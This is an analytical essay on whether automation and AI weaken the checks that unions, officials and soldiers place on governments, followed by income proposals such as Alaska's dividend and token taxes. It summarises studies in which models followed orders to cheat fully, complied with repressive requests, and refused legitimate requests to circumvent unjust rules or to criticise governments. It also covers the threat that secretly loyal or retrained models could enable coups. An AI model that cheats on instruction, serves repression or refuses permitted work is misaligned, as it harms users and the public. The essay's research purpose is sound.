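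Chilton and Versteeg found that governments behaved better where the constitution protected the right to form unions or political parties. Constitutional rights that people exercise alone, such as free speech, made no detectable difference. They argue that a right to unionize creates unions, which have both a reason to defend the right and the means to do it. A union has members, money, lawyers and someone whose job is to notice a violation. A person whom the police stop from speaking has a grievance but usually none of these. Their later book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), adds religious freedom to the rights that organizations can defend. Linos, in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, reviews the book favorably as a guide to resisting populist leaders.

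Such rights can help even under an autocrat. Summary, Judgment, a blog discussing the book, explains that rulers like Vladimir Putin and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan value their constitutions because they have used them to gain sweeping powers. These rulers want to appear to follow the rules, so they can find it hard to ignore an organization that points out a violation. But Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it.

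The statistics don't establish causation. A country with strong unions may write union rights into its constitution because the unions demanded it. The unions' strength would then explain both why the rights were written down and why they are respected. If so, there is less reason to expect that adding a right to a constitution would give power to a group that had none.

### Which protections go first

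Governments that want to escape control seem to recognize that organizations can constrain them. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. Freedom of expression is often the first protection to go. Governments in 32 of the 44 countries had increased media censorship. Repression of civil society organizations had worsened in 30 of them, or 68%, up from 49% a year earlier. Elections had become less free and fair in only 20. A government can therefore weaken the people who would report or contest an injustice while most of the population can still vote.

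Britain is one of ten countries new to the list, mainly because of a decline in freedom of expression and the media. The claimant can still vote and appeal, but she may find it harder to get anyone to report a wrongful cut. In the United States, the score for how well Congress restrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The score for elections stayed the same, partly because V-Dem reassesses it only in election years. All these scores depend on the judgments of experts, who might become more pessimistic at the same time, but the fall for Congress is too large to dismiss for that reason.

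Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those are now autocracies. Eight of the other 13 joined the list within the last two years, so it is too soon to know how they will end up. Ten other countries have reversed a decline. Five of them, including Brazil and Poland, did so before democracy broke down, and three restored it soon afterwards. Zambia, one of those three, has since slipped back. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord et al., 2025) found that countries reversed about half of all such declines since 1900 and nearly three quarters of those in the last thirty years.

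This is encouraging for people who trust political habit, and it makes the outcome in the South look less typical. But most of the recent recoveries began when voters removed a government, as they did in Brazil in 2022, Poland in 2023, and Botswana and Mauritius in 2024. The losing side in each had to give up power because enough officials, soldiers and judges would not help it stay. These recoveries show that a society can repair its institutions while people can still vote a government out and refuse to help it stay, but they don't show whether a society could do so without that leverage.

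### Organizations without leverage

AI could leave every union, party and church legally free to operate while reducing what a government loses by ignoring them. Suppose a government would gain 10 by breaking workers' rights and lose 100 in a general strike. If the workers are scattered, they might have a 5% chance of managing to strike, so the expected loss is only 5 and the government goes ahead. A union that raises the chance to 60% raises the expected loss to 60, and the government holds back. Now suppose machines do most of the work and the government would lose only 10 in a strike. The union is as well organized as before, but the expected loss has dropped to 6, so the government breaks the workers' rights. For those rights to hold, the government would have to lose at least about 17 in a strike.

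On this reasoning, an organization multiplies the leverage its members already have, so it has little power if they have very little. Some organizations would lose more than others. Unions depend most on their members' work, so their rights would probably weaken first. Parties would keep their leverage as long as elections could remove a government. Churches rely on belief, which automation need not reduce, and a ruler who shared the faith might listen to them. The organizations that speak for disabled people in Britain have never been able to call a damaging strike. They rely on public sympathy and on members of Parliament who worry about voters, so automation would weaken them only if it first weakened these sources of support.

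Giles's association of Black men who wanted to vote was an early example of an organization with little leverage. Its members had a clear constitutional right, capable lawyers and thousands of supporters, and the educator Booker T. Washington secretly helped to pay for the lawsuit, but they still lost. Black churches and associations survived in Montgomery, however, and in 1955 they organized a boycott of the city's segregated buses. Most passengers were Black, so the bus company lost much of its income. A federal court then ended the segregation. Organizations can evidently keep people ready to act through decades of weakness, which is a good reason to protect them. But leverage and a sympathetic court took fifty years to arrive, and people whom an automated economy did not need might wait much longer.

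Researchers could test part of this before AI takes over much more work. They could repeat Chilton and Versteeg's comparison in countries and industries where machines have already made strikes less damaging, to see whether governments still respect the right to unionize. If they do, the unions or the written right must provide some protection beyond their members' bargaining power. In the American South, once states have redrawn their electoral maps after 2030, researchers could also use Cascio and Washington's method in reverse, tracking state aid to counties whose Black voters have lost representation. If aid to those counties kept pace with aid elsewhere for a decade, even where Black turnout had fallen, it would be the best evidence so far that a protection can last after the people who won it lose power.

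## Does replacing officials and soldiers with machines remove a check?

A government that loses an election and wants to stay in office needs soldiers to control the streets, police to arrest its opponents, and officials to keep collecting taxes and paying salaries. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, that this need for helpers has long made it hard for a small group to seize power, because any of the helpers may refuse. AI systems that did the helpers' work would remove this obstacle, especially if they obeyed one leader instead of the law, or if their builders had secretly made them loyal to someone.

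### What helpers do with bad orders

Officials and soldiers can check a leader without openly rebelling. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and enough members got into the building to vote the decree down, 190 to 0, within a few hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

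A large plan is hard to keep secret because any helper can leak it. Suppose a plan needs 5,000 people, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. With 20 people, it is about 98%. A refusal usually achieves less than a leak, because the leader can give the work to somebody else. If a tenth of the 5,000 refuse, 4,500 are left. In practice, people also watch one another, so one refusal may lead to others, and fear may keep everybody quiet. A leak also has to reach someone who can act on it, and Robodebt ran for years despite officials' doubts.

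People have often obeyed far worse orders. The historian Christopher Browning describes one of the best-documented cases in *Ordinary Men* (1992). On July 13, 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp told the roughly 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, most of them middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, to kill the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. Trapp said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. Others found ways to drop out during the day, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of the men assigned to shoot kept shooting until they had killed about 1,500 people.

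How much protection people lose when machines replace officials and soldiers depends on how often they would have refused orders. Obedient machines would have changed little at Józefów, but they might have changed the outcome in Seoul. Historians can't work out the rate of refusal from the record, partly because rulers who expect refusals may never give the order.

### When the instruction is to cheat

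In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people and machines the same dishonest instructions and counted how many followed them. They used two tasks that are well established in research on cheating. In the first, participants see ten die rolls on a screen and report them, earning from one cent for reporting a 1 up to six cents for a 6, so they can earn more by lying. In the second, participants earn money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declare their income and lose 35% of the declared amount to a tax that goes to the Red Cross.

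For the die-roll task, 390 people wrote instructions telling someone else how to report the rolls. Another 975 people, called human agents, and OpenAI's GPT-4 received these instructions and reported the rolls. The human agents could earn a bonus by following the instructions. The tax task had 869 human agents. The whole project included 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The table shows the results when the instruction was to cheat as much as possible.

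| Response to an instruction to cheat fully | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls: cheated fully | 42% | 93% |
| Tax: cheated fully | 26% | 61% |
| Tax: cheated partly | 39% | 4% |
| Tax: declared everything | 35% | 35% |

In the tax task, people were no more likely than GPT-4 to be completely honest. The main difference was that people more often followed the instruction halfway, declaring some of the income and hiding the rest, which GPT-4 hardly ever did. A reluctant official who applies a harsh rule leniently does something similar, and so did the soldiers in Seoul. If this pattern holds more widely, studies that count only outright refusals will miss much of how people act as a check.

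Köbis and colleagues also tested whether warnings would make models more honest. Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 carried out between 79% and 98% of the instructions to cheat fully on die rolls. The three warnings were a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting. Each was placed either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of them. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. Warnings worked somewhat better in the tax task, where the prohibition was again the most effective.

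Prohibitions written into a machine are a poor safeguard against the people in charge. Somebody has to foresee each abuse and prohibit it, and whoever runs the system can leave the prohibition out.

Using machines also made the people giving orders less honest. In two earlier experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, about 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to write an exact rule for a simple computer program, but only about 15% did when they could set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit and leave the details to the program. A minister who asked an AI system for savings could likewise leave the details to the system, and nobody would have to write down the unlawful step. In another experiment, people choosing an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more willing to pick a fully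 dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

Developers have since replaced all four AI models, so the percentages are weak evidence about models in use at the end of 2026. The human participants probably disobeyed more often than real officials or soldiers would. A participant who disobeyed lost a small bonus, whereas an official might lose a job and a pension, and a soldier might go to prison. The participants were also anonymous strangers with no commander and no comrades to let down. Browning thought that many of the men at Józefów kept shooting because they did not want to leave it to the others.

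### Asking models for help with power

Current models refuse some requests that would shift power from one person to another. In October 2026, Martorell and colleagues measured how often 24 models did so, half of them from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They wrote 768 requests in English, 192 for each kind in the table, and sent each request once to every model.

| What the user wants | Share refused |
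|---|---|
| To gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something that shifts no power but that models often decline, such as dark fiction | 20.3% |

Each of the 24 models refused requests to take power from others more often than requests to weaken someone else, and refused those more often than requests to gain power at nobody's expense. The overall refusal rate of 23.6% is not much higher than the rate for requests unrelated to power, so it could partly reflect general caution. But refusals rose from 13.8% when the user wanted to take power from one individual to 41.3% when a whole society would lose it, and requests that shifted no power showed no such rise. Models also refused users who already held a dominant position somewhat more often. Both differences favor the powerless,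 though the second appeared only when the researchers pooled all the requests about power.

A language model classified each response as a refusal if nothing significant in it would help the user reach the goal. The model received only the request and the response. Ignoring the request therefore counted as a refusal, but giving some help after a warning did not. To check these verdicts, people labeled 60 responses without seeing them, and the model's verdict matched the majority label on 88%. The people often disagreed with each other because it isn't always obvious whether vague advice is help.

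The 41.3% does not estimate how many coups models would refuse to join, because Martorell and colleagues left illegal methods out of the requests about power. Many people seek power legitimately, and a model that refused to help anyone unseat a rival would be useless to opposition parties. The models also answered with their reasoning switched off, and in an early check on eight of them, switching it on lowered refusals on average.

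The average refusal rate may matter less than the spread between models. Across models, refusal rates for requests to gain, remove or take power ranged from about 1% to about 35%. Someone planning to abuse power needs only one capable model that will do the work, so refusals by the others give little protection unless those models are much better at the job. A leader who needs an army has less choice, because a country usually has only one.

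In an automated government, many orders would come from other AI systems. When Martorell and colleagues rewrote the requests so that the user was an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse to help it take power about doubled. Such refusals might slow an abuse carried out by a chain of machines. But the agents in the test asked for power for themselves, so the result may not apply to a system passing on a minister's instruction.

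The political scientist Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, tested more openly repressive requests, such as building a mass surveillance system or finding a company's critics so that the company could go after them. AI models again served as judges and scored each response from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 meant the model had refused or seriously resisted the harmful part. In the first round, in March 2026, Hall gave 138 scenarios to five models. The Claude and GPT models resisted every plain request, Grok 4 complied with half of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. All five complied with almost all of the hardest scenarios.

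The latest available scores come second-hand from *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post that copied the test's public results on July 20, 2026. By then the organizers had tested 20 models on 103 scenarios they had withheld from publication. Claude Fable 5 resisted in 91.3% of them, Kimi K3 in 90.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 85.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 11.7%. Kimi and DeepSeek are both Chinese, so the developer's country alone cannot explain the differences.

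The high scores show that developers can teach models to refuse repressive requests if they want to. Anthropic now uses Hall's test to train and evaluate Claude, as Hall's newsletter Free Systems reported when the company released Claude Opus 4.8. Training on scenarios like those in the test can raise a model's score without making it equally reliable in other situations. Keeping some scenarios secret reduces that problem, though the secret scenarios may still resemble the published ones more than they resemble real orders.

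### Whose rules a model keeps

Some human helpers protect people by breaking rules, as the Ontario caseworkers did when they tricked the welfare software. A model that follows the rules would not do this, no matter how badly the software harmed people.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how models respond when someone asks for help getting around a rule that does not deserve obedience. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests about rules imposed by governments, employers, landlords, automated systems and others. In some cases the authority had no right to make the rule, and in others the rule was indefensible, it was being applied unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. A comparison group involved fair rules. Automated checks removed cases in which a moderate, impartial reader would need persuading that the rule was unjust.

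The researchers gave these requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The models refused 75.4% of the requests to get around bad rules, including requests that carried no separate danger. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases. Since they helped in only about a quarter of cases, they must have discussed the problem and still refused in at least about a third.

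This is less serious than it sounds for a claimant who can still appeal, because they do not usually need to break a rule. Pattison and colleagues deliberately left out requests for help with a complaint or a lawyer. Models often give such help, as the surge of AI-written claims in German social courts suggests. But someone living under a government that had abolished appeals might have no lawful way to object, and the same model would then be much less useful to them.

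Together with the results on requests for power, the 75.4% figure suggests that models may object more to breaking rules than to using lawful means to dominate people. The two studies used different requests, judges and models, so their percentages should not be compared directly. But a tendency to follow rules would help whoever writes them. In 1898, delegates in Louisiana used a constitution to take the vote from Black men, and a machine that applied the constitution's literacy test exactly as written would have helped them.

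Refusals can also follow a government's wishes about what people may say. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about speech, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34% of requests about governments that restrict speech and 14% of requests about governments that permit it. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing the Thai law against insulting the monarch, even though the Board sent its requests from Australia, where such a flyer is legal.

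The Board used only a small number of prompts and could not tell what caused the difference. Developers might have deliberately imposed restrictions, or the models might have learned caution from their training data. Some of the caution could be well meant, since a person caught with a protest flyer in a repressive country may go to prison, and models that advised against protesting there often mentioned safety. But this caution does not protect the government's other victims, who may need somebody to protest on their behalf.

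*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied only the country in otherwise identical requests. Chinese-developed models refused far more often when the political activity was in China than in a foreign or fictional country. They were also more reluctant to help people organize than to help them express an opinion, even when the organizing was peaceful and supported the government. This matters for people without power, who have little leverage unless they organize. The design cannot show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, since the models also differ from others in their data and training. But it does show that a high refusal rate can be a form of control as well as a restraint on it.

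### When the owner can retrain the model

Leaders have long tried to replace people who obstruct them, as the Australian government did with tribunal members during Robodebt. But replacing a large part of a civil service or an army takes time, the new recruits may have scruples too, and the people who leave can tell others why. The owner of an AI model can retrain it without dismissing anybody, then use the new version everywhere.

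Copies of one model also tend to respond alike. Suppose 1,000 officials each have a 10% chance of refusing an unlawful order. If they decide independently, about 100 will refuse, and it is practically certain that at least one will. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model do the same jobs, with a 10% chance that they all refuse and the order fails, and a 90% chance that none refuses. The average refusal rate is the same, but usually there is no dissent. Real copies' responses vary somewhat with chance and wording, but they are much more alike than those of 1,000 people.

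This uniformity could sometimes help the powerless. If a model reliably rejected unlawful orders, every copy would refuse them, whereas no civil service has ever refused an order unanimously. Threats against family, which can sway officials, would not work on it either. Replacing officials with such a model might therefore strengthen the check they provided. But a leader who owned the model could first test an order on a private copy and, if it refused, change the model before giving the order for real.

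Much depends on who owns the model. A ministry that rents one usually has to accept the developer's restrictions, find another supplier or put pressure on the developer. The US government has already tried pressure. Hall recounts that after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. A ministry that can download a model and run it on its own computers can retrain it to remove its refusals without asking the developer.

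Hall thinks that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around restraints inside a model, and that restraints on such people must therefore come from outside it. This seems right as long as a few people can change the model privately. The check would then be the engineers, security staff and auditors whose help the owner needed to change it. They could refuse or leak, as officials can, but there would be far fewer of them. In the earlier example, a group of 5,000 would almost certainly leak a secret, while a group of 20 had a 98% chance of keeping it.

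A developer might try to build a model that nobody could retrain. That would protect the powerless from a bad owner, but it would also stop a good owner from correcting mistakes, including bad rules. Hall objects to relying on refusals at all, because the same request can describe honest administration or repression, depending on facts the model does not have. Hall also argues that a company that trains its model to refuse an elected government is overruling the voters' choice. Developers' written rules for their models, and proposals for law-following AI, have to deal with these problems.

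Existing tests cannot show whether a model's refusals would restrain its owner, because they cover models only as their developers released them. A better test would give independent researchers an owner's powers in a sealed setting and ask them to make the model run a simulated benefits office that takes money from people who owe nothing. The main result would be how many people, how much money and how many days the researchers needed to make it comply. Auditors who had not taken part would then try to tell the altered model from the original, using only the records they could expect to see in real life.

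If five people could make the change in a week without auditors noticing, refusal rates like 91.3% would measure protection against ordinary users and junior staff, but not against the owner. If the change took the cooperation of hundreds of people, or if auditors regularly detected it and could stop the model, replacing officials might leave a check of similar strength in place. Researchers would also need to give the same order to experienced officials in a simulated office where disobeying had real consequences. They would need to count delays, softened decisions and reports to outsiders as well as refusals. Officials and models might both behave better than usual if the scenario looked like a test.

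Evidence from real offices would avoid that problem. Public agencies are likely to automate at different speeds and keep different numbers of caseworkers. Researchers could follow similar agencies for several years and compare how often courts and tribunals found their decisions unlawful, how long each unlawful practice lasted, and whether anyone inside the agency had warned about it. If unlawful practices lasted longer where machines had replaced most of the staff, even though the agencies kept equally good records and claimants could appeal just as easily, the most likely explanation would be the loss of those staff.

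## Proposals to secure people's income and ownership

If machines do everyone's work, including that of officials and soldiers, most people will need an income that does not depend on their being useful. A rich automated economy could easily afford one. Suppose annual output per head is $50,000 and the government shares out 5% of it equally, so everyone gets $2,500 a year. If automation raised output per head to $500,000, the same 5% would pay everyone $25,000. Paying that much before automation would take half of the country's output. But it would be harder to guarantee the payment than to afford it, because whoever controlled the economy could end the payment and keep the 5%.

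Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they would give people over capital, meaning the companies and machines that would produce most of the income. Gifts from the rich would give people none. A basic income is a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. A sovereign wealth fund holds investments that belong to the state, while universal basic capital gives people investments of their own. Citizens would have the most control if they owned machines they could switch off. The table shows how each arrangement might end in a country whose courts still worked.

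| Proposal | Who could cancel it | How quickly | What a citizen could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts from the rich | Each giver | At once | Ask someone else |
| Basic income | The legislature | By the next budget | Vote, protest, or sue if the law guarantees the payment |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government, by keeping the earnings | By the next budget | Vote, protest, or sue if the law guarantees a share |
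| Universal basic capital | The legislature, by seizing or heavily taxing shares; a company's main owners, by withholding dividends | Months or years | Sue, vote as a shareholder, or sell |
| Capital with off switches | Anyone able to seize or disable the switches | As fast as they could do it | Stop the machines |

### Who controls the capital

A basic income is safer than a gift because ending it takes a public decision, but its recipients would be in much the same position as people who claim Universal Credit today. They could influence the owners of AI only by electing politicians who would tax and regulate those owners. Some proposals would provide free food, housing and other services instead of cash, but a legislature could cut those too.

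A sovereign wealth fund has an advantage over a tax when companies can move, because the state keeps receiving dividends and voting as a shareholder wherever a company does business. But the fund also gives money to whoever runs the state. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) points out that Vladimir Putin is draining Russia's fund for the war in Ukraine, and that Iran has used its fund to finance Hezbollah and Hamas. Norway has used its oil wealth far better, but Norwegians could already vote out their government. In a country without real elections, a fund would make the rulers even less dependent on the public.

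Universal basic capital would give each person shares, but people might sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many quickly sold theirs for very little. The usual remedy proposed is to restrict sales, and perhaps also borrowing against future income. American law already does this for social security. Such a restriction would keep a person in debt from giving up a lifetime's income to pay this month's rent, but it would also stop her from raising money in an emergency. A legislature could still repeal the restriction later or tax the dividends away.

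Small shareholders are also easy to outvote. Suppose a company's founders own 30% of its shares and always vote, while millions of citizens own 60% between them. If citizens vote only a third of their shares, they cast 20% of the possible votes and lose to the founders even when they all agree. A public fund that held the 60% and voted it as a block would always outvote the founders. Trammell and Ho suggest a fund partly for this reason, and accept that an assertive, democratically run one might give citizens more control in practice than scattered shares would. But someone who wanted control of the citizens' votes could then try to capture the fund's managers. They also mention letting minority shareholders veto certain changes, which could stop the founders from abolishing the citizens' dividend, for example.

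Trammell and Ho ask why the state should give people shares if they could buy them with a basic income. One reason is that widespread ownership protects even people who own nothing, since everybody is safer if it keeps a few owners from becoming rich enough to field their own swarms of drones. A person deciding whether to buy one more share would probably ignore that benefit to others, so too few people would buy.

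Giving citizens off switches would go further by replacing the leverage they lose when they can no longer strike. Suppose ten million citizens could each stop one ten-millionth of a country's robots and data centers. One angry person would do almost no harm, but three million acting together would stop 30% of production. People who have never been able to work, and so can't strike today, would also have a switch.

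A hacker who found a flaw in the devices might stop all the machines at once, and the first people to suffer could be those who depend on hospitals and home care. Trammell and Ho acknowledge immense risks and present the idea mainly to show what tangible control would mean. Designers could reduce the danger by leaving out essential services and allowing machines to be paused but not destroyed. That would also make the switches less of a threat to owners, who could wait out a pause if they had enough spare machines. A ruler with a robot army could confiscate the switches, so many people would need to have them before such an army existed.

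### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, long enough to test how well such a payment lasts. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state can invest the principal but can't spend it without another amendment. An ordinary law sets the dividend, requiring the state to take 21% of the fund's net income over the last five years and divide half of that among eligible residents. Since 21% of five years' income is slightly more than one average year's income, residents as a group should get just over half of what the fund earns in an average year.

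Jay Hammond, the governor who proposed the fund, expected recipients to protect the dividend. *The Governor's Solution* (Moss, 2012) explains that people who looked forward to a check would watch how politicians managed the oil money. For more than three decades the state followed the dividend formula. Then oil prices crashed, and in June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, reducing it from $1.362 billion to $696 million. Each resident got $1,022. The legislature met the next month but did not vote to override him.

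A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula committed the money automatically. They lost in 2017, when the state supreme court held in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (FindLaw) that the 1976 amendment protected the revenue going into the fund but not the income coming out. The legislature and governor could spend or withhold that income like any other state money. By then the legislature had made a cut of its own, and the Alaska Department of Law concluded that both cuts were constitutional.

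Alaska has not followed its dividend formula since 2015. The formula would have paid each resident about $3,800 in 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but residents got $1,000, the lowest amount after inflation since the dividend began (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026). The latest payment, which started going out on October 1, 2026, was $1,200, including $200 that the Permanent Fund Dividend Division describes as energy relief (*2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The war in Iran had raised oil prices and given the state extra revenue.

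Voters still have some influence. Since 2020, Alaska lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in others, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that cites Alaska as a precedent, lists dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,702 in 2024. Oil was also expensive in 2022, so the election can't explain all of that year's payment.

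Legislators cut the dividend partly because the fund now pays for more than half of the state's operations. In spring 2026, an Alaska House committee budgeted a dividend of about $3,800, to be paid partly from savings. The full House cut it to about $1,500, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026), and Senate leaders wanted $1,000. One of them, Bert Stedman, said that schools were falling apart and asked whether people wanted a school or a large check.

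But lawmakers could have raised the money in other ways. Taking $1,000 from everybody costs someone who earns $10,000 10% of her income and someone who earns $200,000 0.5%. Economists compare the cuts to a regressive tax, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). Alaska had repealed its income tax when it set up the dividend, and Hammond later regretted not vetoing the repeal. He thought the repeal had cut "the cord that attaches the public's purse to the fingers of the politicians". People who pay no tax have less reason to watch what the state spends.

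Alaska is only one small state, but its constitution still prevents the government from spending the fund's principal, while the dividend, which depended on an ordinary law and voters' attention, fell to about a quarter of the amount set by the formula. The dividend fell even though Alaska was a working democracy whose government still needed its people.

In January 2026 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a constitutional amendment that would put half of the state's yearly withdrawal from the fund toward dividends. KTOO's *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula* (2026) estimates that these dividends would have been about $3,200 each. The amendment needed the approval of two thirds of both houses and then of voters, but lawmakers rejected the plan that included it. His elected successor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, also wants to amend the rules for the fund. Keithley (2026), in *The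 Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, warns that an amendment covering only the fund would secure the government's revenue without making families' dividends any safer.

### What governments proposed in 2026

South Korea seems to have come closest in 2026 to giving all its citizens a share of the AI boom, which has brought huge profits to its chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix. In May the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested a "citizen dividend" in a Facebook post. The main share index fell by as much as 5.1%, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea floats ‘citizen dividend’ using AI profits*. El Financiero's *¿Corea del Sur creará su ‘Pensión del Bienestar?* (2026) reports that Kim explained the dividend would come from surplus tax revenue, not a new tax on profits, and that the president's office called the idea his personal opinion.

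By August the government was planning a "Future Response Fund" instead. Business Standard's *South Korea plans chip windfall fund to back youth, AI investment* (2026) describes it as money for AI investment and for helping young people find jobs, buy homes and start families. In December the chairman of the ruling party revived the proposal for a cash payment, now called the "K-Bonus". *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that the opposition criticized it and that a fiscal researcher said the fund's flexibility was not enough to finance a nationwide payment. The party might put the payment in a supplementary budget, but a bonus from one year's surplus would not give people a right to share in later surpluses.

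The chipmakers' own workers have done better than the public. In 2025 SK Hynix agreed to put 10% of its yearly operating profit into a bonus pool, which could come to about 24 trillion won for 2026 if the company earns the expected 239 trillion. Samsung's union then demanded 15% for its chip workers and threatened an 18-day strike. Workers who can stop a chip factory won a fixed share of profits while the public was still waiting for a proposal, as the bargaining view would predict.

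The most detailed plan in the United States is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. A company with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from AI would have to issue as many new shares as it already has and give them to a public fund, which would then own half of the total. Seven commissioners, no more than four from one party, would vote the fund's shares, and the president could remove them only for cause. Each year, 5% of the fund's value would be available for direct payments and public services.

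As in Alaska, the weak point is that legislators could withhold the money. The U.S. Senate bill only authorizes Congress to spend the 5%, so nothing would be paid unless Congress approved it. At that rate, paying everyone $25,000 would take a fund worth $500,000 per person. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) adds that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

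The Trump administration holds stakes in 41 companies, which it acquired without approval from Congress, according to an analysis in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Critics cited there compare the government to a referee with money on one of the teams. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups. Citizens gain nothing directly from such holdings unless a law gives them a share of the returns, and a government that profits from AI companies has a reason to regulate them gently.

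### Token taxes

Governments also need a way to raise the money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend studying a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and AI companies commonly bill for. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the tax were 10%, the AI company would pay the government 10 cents. The tax would apply where the customer is, so a company could not avoid it by moving its data center abroad.

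Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax before they lose their reason to look after people. Acting early makes sense if AI revenue would turn governments into rentier states, because voters and workers still have leverage. But governments could later repeal the tax, and the revenue it raises is itself the kind that would free them from needing their people. The tax also wouldn't determine who gets the money.

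The tax might not raise enough, either. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use, to avoid discouraging investment. A 10% tax could then pay for a transfer of 5% of output only if consumers' purchases of AI equaled half of all output. A firm that replaced its whole claims department with AI would owe no tax on the tokens it used. A general sales tax would cover what that firm sells, so governments would probably need one as well.

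Collecting the tax would be difficult too. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies that run the models count and report the tokens. Where the count was unreliable, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. The researchers admit that nobody has yet made the first two methods reliable. Companies could also avoid the tax by running downloaded models on their own computers, so Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips.

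Charging a token tax where AI is used would partly address an injustice in most of the other proposals. An American wealth fund would pay Americans, even if AI also put people out of work in Kenya or Bangladesh. The tax would let countries with no AI companies collect money from foreign ones, though perhaps very little. If people in a poor country spent an average of $20 a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise $2 per person. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues reply that a coalition of countries would be harder to pressure, and note that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. The poorest countries, however, would have the least to offer such a coalition.

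### Keeping people economically useful

Drago and Laine would rather preserve people's leverage than compensate them for losing it. They want developers to speed up technologies that make people more productive and hold back those that replace them, so that governments and companies still gain by investing in people. If this worked, no one would have to defend a payment that the government had no reason to make. The claimant would not get a job, but she would keep her current allies among workers and taxpayers.

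But a tool can make people more productive without giving them any leverage. Suppose a worker using AI produces $300,000 a year and the AI alone would produce $200,000. The employer would pay the worker up to $100,000. If a better model raises these figures to $500,000 and $490,000, the worker produces far more than before, but the employer would pay at most $10,000. People keep their leverage only if the gap between the two figures stays wide, and developers have no particular reason to keep it wide.

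The main objection, which comes from Drago and Laine's own theory, is competition. A company that kept its workers after AI could replace them would have higher costs than one that dismissed them, and a country that required companies to keep their workers might fall behind its neighbors. Drago and Laine reply that the direction of technology is not fixed. Iron, for example, spread power that bronze had concentrated. They also expect progress to be gradual, with the limits of robotics slowing the automation of physical work.

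That reply makes the plan more plausible for the next several years than for an economy in which machines do everything better than people. Even a delay could be valuable, because people could use their remaining leverage to get a dividend written into a constitution or to obtain shares of their own. Alaskans had that leverage for more than thirty years, while the state paid the dividend according to the formula, but they never wrote the dividend into their constitution.

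## Proposals to limit what the powerful can do with AI

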